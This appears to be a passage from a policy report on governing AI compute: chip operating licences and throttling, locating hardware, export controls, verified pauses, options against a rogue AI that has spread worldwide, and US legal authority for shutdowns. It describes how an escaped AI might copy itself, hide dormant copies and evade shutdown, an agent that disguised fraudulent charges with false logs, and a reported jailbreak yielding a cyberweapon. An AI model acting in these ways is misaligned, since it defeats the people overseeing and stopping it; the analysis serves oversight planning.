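Counting operations could also support rules about the size of training runs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want chips to halt training above a set number of operations, as part of a worldwide system for pausing AI development. They accept that a fixed limit would soon become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. A simple meter also couldn't distinguish the arithmetic of a weather forecast from that of a language model. Petrie suggests that later versions might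 license only particular models or tasks.

According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, data traffic and power use. But Nvidia made them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari would use them only for domestic rules, where the companies cooperate.

A prepaid meter has a loophole that a fixed expiry date doesn't, because idle chips don't use up their allowance. An owner who was refused a new allowance could leave nine tenths of the chips powered on but idle, run the rest until their allowances ran out, and then start on the next tenth. A meter that counted clock cycles instead of operations would largely close this loophole, because idle chips would use up their allowance too.

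### How long a refused owner can keep computing

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips with operating licences, and the authority decides to stop renewing them. The developer has been renewing each licence just before it runs out and has never held more than one per chip. Each chip then keeps working until its current licence expires, which depends on the length of the licence and when it was last renewed.

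| Length of licence | Average time left | Longest time left | Longest time on a tenth of the chips, if the licence counts operations | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 10 days | 365 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 300 days | About 12 |
| 180 days | 90 days | 180 days | Nearly 5 years | About 2 |

If the chips' licences expire on different dates, spread evenly, the developer loses capacity gradually and has half of it left at the average time in the table. In the embedded design, each valid licence adds to the allowance, so an owner who expected a cut-off could renew early and often to keep the chips running longer after it. The authority would have to keep count of the licences it had issued.

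A one-day licence stops the chips somewhat sooner than cutting the grid supply and turning back the fuel tankers, which took 48 hours in the earlier example, and it doesn't require police at the gate. With a 180-day licence, the developer might have time to finish training a new model and would certainly have time to go to court. Even one day is too long if an AI system is already copying itself to other machines, so an official facing that emergency would still want someone on site to switch off the power at the breakers.

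Very short licences are risky for lawful users. If the authority's computers went down for more than a day, one-day licences would stop every lawful data centre that depended on them. Petrie recommends that a licence last long enough, perhaps days, to restore communication by some other route. An authority might issue seven-day licences and renew them daily, replacing the old allowance each time instead of adding to it. Lawful users could then keep running for at least six days after a failure began, but an owner who had just been refused renewal could also keep running for at least six days.

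Petrie and colleagues mention a much longer interval for their guarantee processor, which might require a firmware update every three months. Authorities could shorten the interval if the danger grew, but an owner could refuse the update that shortened it and still have up to three months.

Frequent renewal also requires many signatures, more than a million a second if ten million chips with 10,000 blocks each renew daily. Computers could manage that, but officials could not review each request. The system would have to renew every block automatically unless its owner was on a stop list. Adding an owner to that list would end the renewals and so switch off their chips.

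### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip can be slowed instead of shut off when its licence lapses. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation scheme that cuts the chip to 1% of its normal performance. The commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already present in a processor.

Engineers at Princeton have worked out how a chip could slow AI work specifically. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) focus on memory because a chip running a language model spends much of its time fetching data. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and chose four controls. These shrink a fast memory called the L2 cache, reduce its output rate, delay requests to it, and limit access to the smaller memories inside the processor's cores.

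Each control mainly slows one of the two stages of answering a question, which are reading the user's prompt and writing the answer. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed reading by 80% but writing by only 3%. Raising the cache's delay eightfold slowed writing by 80% and reading by 3%. The other two controls slowed reading by about two thirds and writing by less than a fifth. An authority that wanted to slow both stages severely would therefore have to combine controls.

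The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or at most about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. Each control needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit memory cells, a negligible addition. Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The controls generally slowed these far less, except for one physics simulation that relies on the same core memories. Switching off some of the chip's cores, the cruder alternative, slowed nearly everything.

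An official could slow a suspect model on weaker evidence than they would need to shut down a building, because slowing the model for an hour while somebody investigates does much less harm. Ma and Forzani argue that the owner of a slowed chip must either accept slower answers or switch to a weaker model, and that both options reduce the danger.

However, a large owner can offset the slowdown by using more chips. A developer with 100,000 chips slowed by 80% has the equivalent of 20,000 at full speed. Even at RAND's figure of 1% of full speed, the developer has the equivalent of 1,000, which may be enough to serve a model but is hardly enough to train a leading one. The Princeton work also does not specify what would trigger the slowdown. If the trigger is a message from outside, the owner can block it, as Ma and Forzani acknowledge. Making chips run slowly by default and require a licence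 for full speed would solve that problem.

Petrie and colleagues suggest a gentler fallback, a "baseline ruleset" defining work that a chip may do even without a licence. It might allow any computation on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, or let chips run particular models that authorities have approved. A hospital's diagnostic model could then keep running while its cloud provider was in dispute with the government. But owners could refuse to update the baseline, so if an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, there would be no reliable way to take it off the list.

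### Tampering, stolen keys and faults

No chip can withstand every attack by someone who has it in a laboratory, but Ansari argues that it doesn't need to. Companies trying to avoid a rule would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and software, which existing protections can in principle deal with. Well-funded groups and states could also physically attack selected chips, and states could corrupt a design or a factory so that a whole production run was defective. On this view, a safeguard is good enough if it makes cheating more expensive than complying, and if a state that cheats leaves traces inspectors can find.

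Even a rich company that defied a shutdown order would have to alter many thousands of chips, each by delicate work, and rely on employees who might talk. Challenging the order in court seems a better option. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, is an exception because it could build in a way around the switch before manufacture. Petrie proposes that auditors examine the final design, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips to check that they match it.

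A stolen signing key would do far more damage than a tampered chip. The thief could make unlimited licences for every chip that accepted the key, and nobody could replace the key's public half on chips already sold because it is built into the silicon. Petrie would limit the damage by giving each batch of chips a different key and by requiring several parties to sign; "Who could abuse the switch, and how control can be divided" discusses who those parties might be. If a key were lost entirely, its chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Keeping backup copies in several places guards against that but creates more opportunities for theft.

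Lawful owners are most likely to be harmed by faults. An attacker has to get past thousands of blocks, but one broken block may be enough to spoil an honest owner's calculations. If one block in a million fails, a chip with 10,000 blocks has about a 1% chance of containing a faulty one, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 affected chips. Chipmakers already have ways of coping with defective circuits, and Petrie expects the same methods to work here. If they didn't work well, owners would have a good argument against installing the switch.

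### What exists and what still needs years of design

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how ready each is for use. The ratings show that the methods available now mostly depend on people and paperwork, while switches inside the chip are still at the research stage.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies refusing service, export controls, measuring a site's power use, physical inspection |
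| Near term | A register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by software, proof of a chip's software using existing security features |
| Needs research and development | Embedded off-switches, licences that hardware enforces, counting operations on the chip, the guarantee processor |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign, limits built into chips on how fast they exchange data |

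The research category is for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype, a description already slightly out of date for off-switches. Forzani's thesis, dated six days after Ansari's paper, implements its stop-command circuit in the code engineers use to specify a chip, and verifies it on two small graphics-processor designs. Ma and Forzani also cite code that Petrie and Peter Drotos published in 2026 for a security block. Ma and Forzani's own method, which slows a chip by degrees, exists only in simulation. These designs are still some way from a manufactured AI chip with thousands of security blocks that a hostile laboratory has tried and failed to defeat.

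Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. AI is improving quickly at engineering and may shorten the design work, but factories and customers' buying cycles will probably be slower to change. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so a rule that bound them would cover most of the supply for now, but it would cover less if more countries learned to make their own.

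Ansari rates remote disablement as needing technical research, like the other chip mechanisms, but also calls it politically speculative. It would give the states that control chip production power over everyone who imports from them, an objection that better engineering can't settle.

### The chips that are already installed

A rule requiring off-switches in new AI chips would not affect the chips already in use. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the switch, the share without it would fall to a half after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. Actual growth is faster. *AI chips*, a set of databases and analyses from the research group Epoch AI, puts it at 2.6 times over the latest year. The figures below use that growth rate and count the computing power in use on the day the rule starts as 100.

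| Years after the rule starts | Total computing power | Computing power without the switch | Share without the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 260 | 100 | 38% |
| 2 | 676 | 100 | 15% |
| 3 | 1,758 | 100 | 6% |
| 4 | 4,570 | 100 | 2% |

After three years, only about one eighteenth of the computing power lacks the switch. But the third column hasn't changed, because the rule doesn't remove any old chips. The table leaves out the fact that some would wear out or be scrapped, but an owner who couldn't get licences would have good reason to keep old chips running.

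The result depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, the share would fall to 4% after three years instead of 6%. These figures are shares of computing power. The share of the number of chips without the switch would fall more slowly, because each generation of chips is more powerful than the last. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, the number of TPUs (Google's AI chips) shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65% while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI.

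The stock of old chips is very large. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world's total AI computing power in January 2026 at more than that of 15 million H100 chips. One per cent of that, or 150,000 H100s, would have been among the largest clusters in the world in 2024. Old chips would gradually become too few to train the most advanced models of the day, but they would still be adequate for running models, and owners could do more with them as training became more efficient.

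Delay makes this worse, because chips sold before the rule takes effect won't have an off-switch. The total computing power of chips without one is growing 2.6-fold a year, or about 8% a month, so waiting 18 months for a finished design would roughly quadruple it.

The assumption that every new chip has the switch is also optimistic. If 10% of new computing power came from chipmakers the rule didn't cover, 15% of all computing power would lack the switch after three years, and that share would never fall below 10%.

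Firmware licences could work on some of the old chips, since they use security features already in the hardware. They would be easier to defeat than thousands of embedded blocks, and an owner who expected to be refused a licence wouldn't install the update voluntarily. A government could make installation a condition of something owners need, such as technical support from the chipmaker. If some owners chose to go without it, the government would have to find their chips and then rely on inspectors and circuit breakers.

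## Finding the hardware, and hardware in other countries

Stopping a chip that has no built-in off-switch requires finding the building it is in. The largest sites are easy to find. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 140 MW, assuming 1.4 kW per chip including the server and cooling. The chips alone cost $3 billion at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The owner has to apply for a grid connection or permission to build a power plant. Infrared imaging can also detect the heat from an undeclared site, as Ansari notes.

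Developers train their largest models at sites like this because the chips have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest when they are close together. Copies of a finished model don't need to exchange results, so their owner can run each copy on a separate server, even in different countries. The table uses the same assumptions, with eight H100s for each copy.

| Chips | Power | Enough for | What gives the site away |
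|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 kilowatts, like a home car charger | One copy | An invoice for one server |
| 800 | 1.1 MW | 100 copies | A business electricity account and a $24 million chip order |
| 80,000 | 112 MW | 10,000 copies, or a large training run | A substation, planning files, satellite pictures and a $2.4 billion chip order |

A government that wants to halt a developer's next training run needs to find a site the size of the one in the bottom row, and it probably already knows the address. To stop one stolen copy, it would have to find a single server that could be anywhere in the world.

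### Who has the computing power

Most large clusters are in the United States and China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data from Epoch AI that put the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about three quarters and China's at about 15%. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI chip.) A few companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, own much of the American hardware, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. To halt the largest American training runs, the US government would have to deal with perhaps a dozen owners, all subject to US law.

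Smaller installations are more spread out. Gomes also cites a 2024 count of cloud regions, which are areas where cloud companies rent out computers to the public. Thirty countries had at least one region with GPUs. The United States and China, with about 90% of the cluster performance, had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Many of the regions elsewhere are surely small, but somebody who wants to run a few copies of a model doesn't need a big one.

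### Five ways of locating a chip

The search for chips can start with the chipmaker's sales records, which show who first bought each one. But a chip may since have passed through a server maker, a distributor and a leasing company, so Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide registry in which each new holder reports the transfer. Sellers would verify buyers' identities, and auditors would later check the registry against shipments and computing logs. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, where employers withhold money from each pay packet and the tax office later audits some returns.

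Governments currently check much less than this. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on companies to report how much computing they use, and have no independent technical way to verify the figures.

Cloud companies have better records because they bill by the hour. They know how many chips a customer rents, of which type, for how long and with what network connections. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as usable now. A provider can get an automatic warning when a customer's total approaches a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data. But each provider sees only its own share, so a customer who splits the work among five providers may stay below the limit at every one.

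Software can also guess from power use and network traffic whether a job is AI training. Ansari reports that such classifiers reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most alarms can be false when training jobs are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it finds 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 other jobs. About five out of six alarms are then false. The 95% figure also comes from customers who weren't trying to disguise their work.

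Electricity data have a similar weakness. A utility can see that a building draws 50 MW around the clock, but that alone doesn't show that the building is training AI, because climate simulations and financial models also run constantly. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead to false accusations. Small training runs hardly show up in the data. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, roughly as much as a supermarket.

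A timing check can test a chip's location remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the server measures how long the chip takes to sign the number with its secret key and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive early, so cheating on the timing can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

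An owner who managed to copy the secret key out of the chip could leave the key on a computer in Singapore and ship the chip elsewhere. It is also hard to know why a chip has stopped answering, since it may be in Shenzhen, broken or in storage.

Inspectors may eventually have to visit in person. They can count the chips in a data hall and compare serial numbers with the registry, which catches most of the tricks above. They need a right of entry and, in a foreign country, its government's consent. Their visits must also be unannounced, or the owner can move the chips first.

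### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks for exported chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. It would require a way of tracking chips through inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

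The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed the account. Foster's version is still more believable, because timing checks need only a key, a signature and a clock.

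The bill's wording is weaker than its purpose. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The Commerce Department could choose one of about four listed methods, so it might never order inspections. If it did order them, the bill requires only that they be "periodic", not that they be random or at short notice. The department would also have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman admits to having no legal training but is right about the inspections, because an owner who knows the date can prepare.

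Lawmakers have tied the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval three chip bills needed. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. A House leader released the defence bill's text on 8 December, with tighter limits on China's access to AI chips, and a vote could follow within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

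Even in its strongest form, the Chip Security Act would do little to help the US government restrain its own developers. It covers chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, but about three quarters of the cluster performance is in the United States. It would also only locate chips, whereas an operating licence can stop a chip wherever it is. But once chipmakers had built location checks for exports, extending them to domestic sales would be fairly cheap.

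### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly because smugglers hide their sales, but the best-documented case gives a lower limit. Gomes reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide the destination.

At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than 0.05% of the world's AI computing power in January 2026. They could still train a model that the European Union's AI Act would presume has "high impact capabilities", which it does when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 5,300 of them working at 40% of full speed would reach that total in about 55 days. A training run 100 times as large would take them 15 years, so a single network of this size couldn't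 supply enough chips to train the largest models in a practical time. But the same chips could run about 660 copies of a model that somebody else had trained.

The Information has reported more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China, 44 times the value of the Justice Department's case. That figure isn't an estimate of smuggling, because Washington allows some sales to China.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

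A company that can't import a chip can rent one in another country, and until recently US export rules did little to prevent this. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions, according to the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls (BIS, 2026).

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or passes on advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.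 An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. These would draw roughly 1 MW, so the rule covers much smaller sites than any power-based search would find.

Sites count together if their operators link them to share work as a single system. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold at every site by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, for a total of 7,000. This arrangement would be awkward for training a model but would work well for serving one. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether regulators would add them together, and whether to house Chinese customers separately.

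The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this requirement. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

A data centre that misses that deadline and carries on without a licence may "face future export restrictions". The US can block new deliveries, but the existing chips keep running, so the threat is serious for a growing cloud company and mild for an owner who already has enough chips. Enforcement may also be difficult, because BIS has to enforce a rule that it says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations said this had never happened before with a BIS rule, according to *US curbs China's remote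 access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### Open-weight models and copied parameters

All these methods locate hardware, but a model is a file, and it may already have been sent elsewhere by the time a government finds the right building. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send it in about 13 minutes. At that speed, a data centre that ran on diesel for 48 hours after losing its grid supply could send out more than 200 copies.

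Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal one. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs let people run compressed versions on home computers, where no cloud company can see them. In one experiment, removing a model's safety training took ten examples and cost less than 20 cents. Reaching a given level of performance also takes less hardware than it used to. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024.

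A switch on a building therefore can't recall a published model. A government can at most limit how many copies run, and the case for physical safeguards is stronger for that purpose. Suppose an eight-chip server can run 100 AI agents at once. Someone who wants a million agents to run a huge fraud or replace a large company's workforce would need 10,000 servers, with 80,000 chips. The chips would cost $2.4 billion and the site would need a substation, as shown in the bottom row of the table at the start of this section.

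This reply holds for anything that needs many chips. A person who wants help with one break-in or one weapon can get it from a single server, which inspectors will not notice. The reply also gets weaker each year as efficiency improves, because the same 80,000 chips will run more agents next year than this year.

Gomes concludes instead that governments should worry less about who has the models and more about the hardware they run on. Most countries can't train a leading model, and smaller open-weight models are one of the few ways they can have AI that a foreign company can't switch off. If rich countries restrict those models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips and unregulated providers, where oversight is weakest. Gomes proposes building safeguards into chips and having an international body supervise them. This account of the problem is persuasive,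 but, as Gomes acknowledges, the safeguards wouldn't cover existing hardware, including every home computer that can already run a model.

### When one country stops and another doesn't

A US government that halted its own developers would leave Chinese ones running, because owners of clusters in China don't have to obey American law. As a rough estimate from the 2025 shares, if American computing power stayed at 75 units while China's grew from 15 at the recent worldwide rate of 2.6-fold a year, China would catch up in about 20 months. Export controls would probably lengthen that time, since China's growth depends on the chips it can buy or make. Catching up in computing power would help China build the best model but wouldn't guarantee it.

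How far a shutdown would set a country back against its rivals depends heavily on what it stops. Shutting down one developer for a week to deal with one dangerous system would barely change the country's position. A general halt lasting two years could lose it the lead altogether, and a government that expected this would be slow to order one. The UK government has refused to take a shutdown power at all, for reasons covered in "Who may lawfully order a shutdown".

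Fear of losing the lead is a weaker argument against stopping when the danger is a system that nobody can control, because a rival that carried on with the same kind of system would take the lead but also face the same danger. But each government would have to believe this about its own developers as well as the other side's, while the companies' lobbyists told it the opposite.

A country may also need systems shut down in places where it has no authority. If a dangerous system has copies in Virginia and Malaysia, an American order can stop only the copies in Virginia. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sees two possibilities for the rest: coordinating with the other country or violating its sovereignty.

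### What a jointly verified pause would require

In a mutual pause, each country halts the largest training runs on condition that the other does the same. The appeal is that neither would lose the lead by stopping. Ansari lists several proposals of this kind. One would create an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

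Trust between the United States and China is low, so each would want proof. Registries, chain-of-custody records and log reviews like those Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could supply some of it, but each check would require a government to hand over information it normally keeps secret.

| What the other side wants to know | What a country would have to reveal | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|
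| Are there hidden data centres? | Addresses and power capacity of every large site, with visits to suspicious buildings | In a war, this is a list of targets |
| Are any chips missing? | Serial numbers, buyers and transfers | It would expose military and intelligence purchases |
| Is anyone training a large model? | Computing logs, power readings and network traffic | Logs may reveal how a company designs its models |
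| Is anyone stockpiling chips for later? | Factory output and shipments | It would expose industrial capacity and weak points in supply |

The third row is the hardest. A tamper-proof operation counter on each chip would let inspectors confirm, without reading the logs, that no large training run had taken place. Another idea is a mathematical proof that a company trained a model as it had declared. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are also the least mature.

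Ansari would accept checks that make cheating leave traces, like the seals, cameras and records that nuclear inspectors use. AI chips are somewhat harder to check this way than enriched uranium, because civilian users such as banks and hospitals need them every day, so inspectors can't seal the data halls that house them.

A cruder pause would need less advanced tools. Two governments could agree to switch off certain large training sites, or to hold each one to a tenth of its normal power. They could check compliance with meters at the substation and with infrared images, which require no access to the site. Neither side would have to show the other any logs. However, everything else at those sites would stop too, so the countries would first have to move their ordinary customers elsewhere. The agreement would also cover only the listed sites, which makes finding hidden ones more important.

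A small amount of cheating would be tolerable if the aim is to prevent the largest training runs. The 5,300 smuggled chips in the Justice Department's case couldn't complete one even in a decade. A pause on serving models would be far harder to verify, since a single hidden server would violate it.

### When a system has already spread across the world

Suppose that these measures fail and a hostile AI system is running on computers in many countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who thought that unplugging AI worldwide would be almost impossible, considers three options that the United States might use alone and at short notice. All are for a system that threatens the survival of the government or of people in general.

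| Option | Verdict | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics | Highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances | The effect on computers is uncertain, the damage to society would be immense, and other nuclear powers might retaliate |
| A worldwide internet shutdown | Might slow the system's spread, but is unlikely to be fully effective | The network has too many alternative routes, and societies depend on it |
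| Specialised AI programs that compete with the system or delete it | Relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative | The programs might lose, or might themselves get out of control |

The first option could easily leave humanity worse off than the AI. People would lose the electricity and communications they need to organise any further response, while the AI might restore itself from a backup. It would also look to other governments like the start of a nuclear war.

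Even a successful internet shutdown would contain the system without removing it. People would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole network in time. A capable system might also find ways to communicate over whatever parts remained connected.

Vermeer's third option, sending a program to hunt down a capable AI, depends on a trade-off. The program would need a good deal of independence to succeed, but the more independence it has, the harder it is to control. It would have a large advantage in computing power, because it could use whole data centres while the escaped system might have to rely on scattered devices and keep getting past their defences. That advantage disappears if the people trying to stop the AI have switched off their own data centres, or if the escaped system is running in someone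 else's data centre.

Vermeer left out power cuts to individual data centres because they don't have global reach, but thinks such local measures are probably critical to any overall strategy. They would have to stay in force for some time. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring power and networks before removing an adversarial AI would undo the shutdown, since the AI may have left dormant copies on many devices. Each country would therefore need to know that its neighbours had removed the AI before it reconnected to them.

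None of Vermeer's three options is likely to work reliably, even if the authorities accept terrible side effects. The study concludes that prevention matters most, and that governments should make arrangements with one another beforehand, because many local and national shutdowns at once may do more good than one drastic act by a single country. An American official who needs a data centre in Malaysia switched off quickly is more likely to succeed if a Malaysian counterpart has already agreed what counts as an emergency and knows which breaker to open.

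## Who may lawfully order a shutdown

Officials need legal authority to order a breaker opened, even if they know which one. Colgan and colleagues found that no US official could both quickly and lawfully have the power cut to stop an escaped AI system. If the companies involved wouldn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

This conclusion is about moderately dangerous systems, such as the agent that disguised its takings as consulting fees. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. In a lesser emergency, a utility or data-centre operator would probably ask to see the legal authority before cutting off a customer, who could sue if there were none.

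### Emergency powers over electricity

The federal government's broadest power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it lets the Energy Department require almost any temporary change in how the US electricity system operates. But under the federal rules that PJM (2024) reproduces, the department can order "the temporary connection of facilities, or the generation or delivery of electricity" to relieve an emergency, and disconnecting a customer isn't on that list. A government lawyer could argue that delivering electricity to one place implies withholding it from another, but that argument is much stronger during a power shortage.

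The department has used this power often in 2026, but to keep facilities running rather than shut them down. Spotlight PA (2026) counted six emergency authorisations between May and July for PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, whose grid stretches from Montana to Louisiana. They included permission to make data centres run on their own generators. An earlier order kept the Campbell power plant in Michigan open after state and federal regulators had decided that the grid didn't need it. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes the resulting litigation over who should pay. An order to turn off a data centre would surely be challenged in court too.

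Section 202(c) might work better against a data centre with its own power plant. The rules apply to corporations that own or operate generating equipment, so the department could perhaps order such a site to deliver its whole output to the grid, leaving nothing for the chips. This use of the law is speculative. The site would need a grid connection, and the department would still need an emergency that the extra electricity could plausibly relieve.

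States have jurisdiction over data centres as electricity customers, as Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* explains. Utilities can normally disconnect a customer over unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, and Texas has added grid emergencies as a reason to disconnect large sites. A state could pass a law that also allows disconnection over dangerous AI systems.

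Lawyers disagree about whether general emergency laws would help. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* rates three of them among the most promising for supervising AI: the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with threats from abroad; and export controls. But an analysis in Lawfare concludes that courts would probably reject the economic powers act as a basis for making American companies submit their models for vetting, and that the Defense Production Act would be a shaky basis. Because a shutdown is a more drastic demand than vetting, it seems safer to plan around the Lawfare view.

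### Court orders

A judge can order a data-centre operator to switch off a tenant's machines, whether or not the site has diesel generators or its own reactor, and whether or not the grid is short of power. Anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose rising fines or jail. Getting an order may not take very long. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. In April 2011 the Justice Department got one against Coreflood, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal banking passwords. The order let officials replace the criminals' control servers with one of their own, which sent the malicious program a command to stop running. This is an encouraging precedent, because the program was on a huge number of machines that officials couldn't have visited. But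 the defendants were anonymous criminals who didn't turn up to argue, whereas an AI developer would send its lawyers at once.

The government would also need a legal claim. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the agent's disguised charges look like fraud, and a federal statute lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a fraud in progress. But the statute refers to a "person" who is breaking the law. The agent isn't a person, and false logs have deceived the firm running it. A judge who heard that hospitals were under attack might well find a way to grant the order anyway, but an official couldn't count on it.

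### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

The US government has already forced two leading models offline within hours, without cutting their power. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. It ordered the company to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

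The department was most likely using export-control law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. Officials had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one to bar every foreign national in the world from an AI model.

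Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but open to challenge. Export law fits a model's parameters best, because they are the technology itself, but a customer who sends questions to the model never receives them, so it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that one rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from all countries.

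The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow way round the safeguards, which exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

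Anthropic complied with the ban before disputing it. CEPA, a Washington research institute focused on Europe, reports that the department lifted the ban after several weeks and that the cut-off hurt people who were using the models to defend computer networks.

Colgan and colleagues are still right about electricity, but this case shows that officials can stop a commercial service in one evening if the developer cooperates. Developers have strong reasons to cooperate, because a person who wilfully breaks export-control law can go to prison for up to 20 years, and Congress has exempted these controls from most of the usual ways to challenge an agency in court.

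Export law is nevertheless a poor general tool for shutting down AI models. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the letter while still serving Americans, and its American staff could have kept running the models internally. Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process for doing so.

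### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

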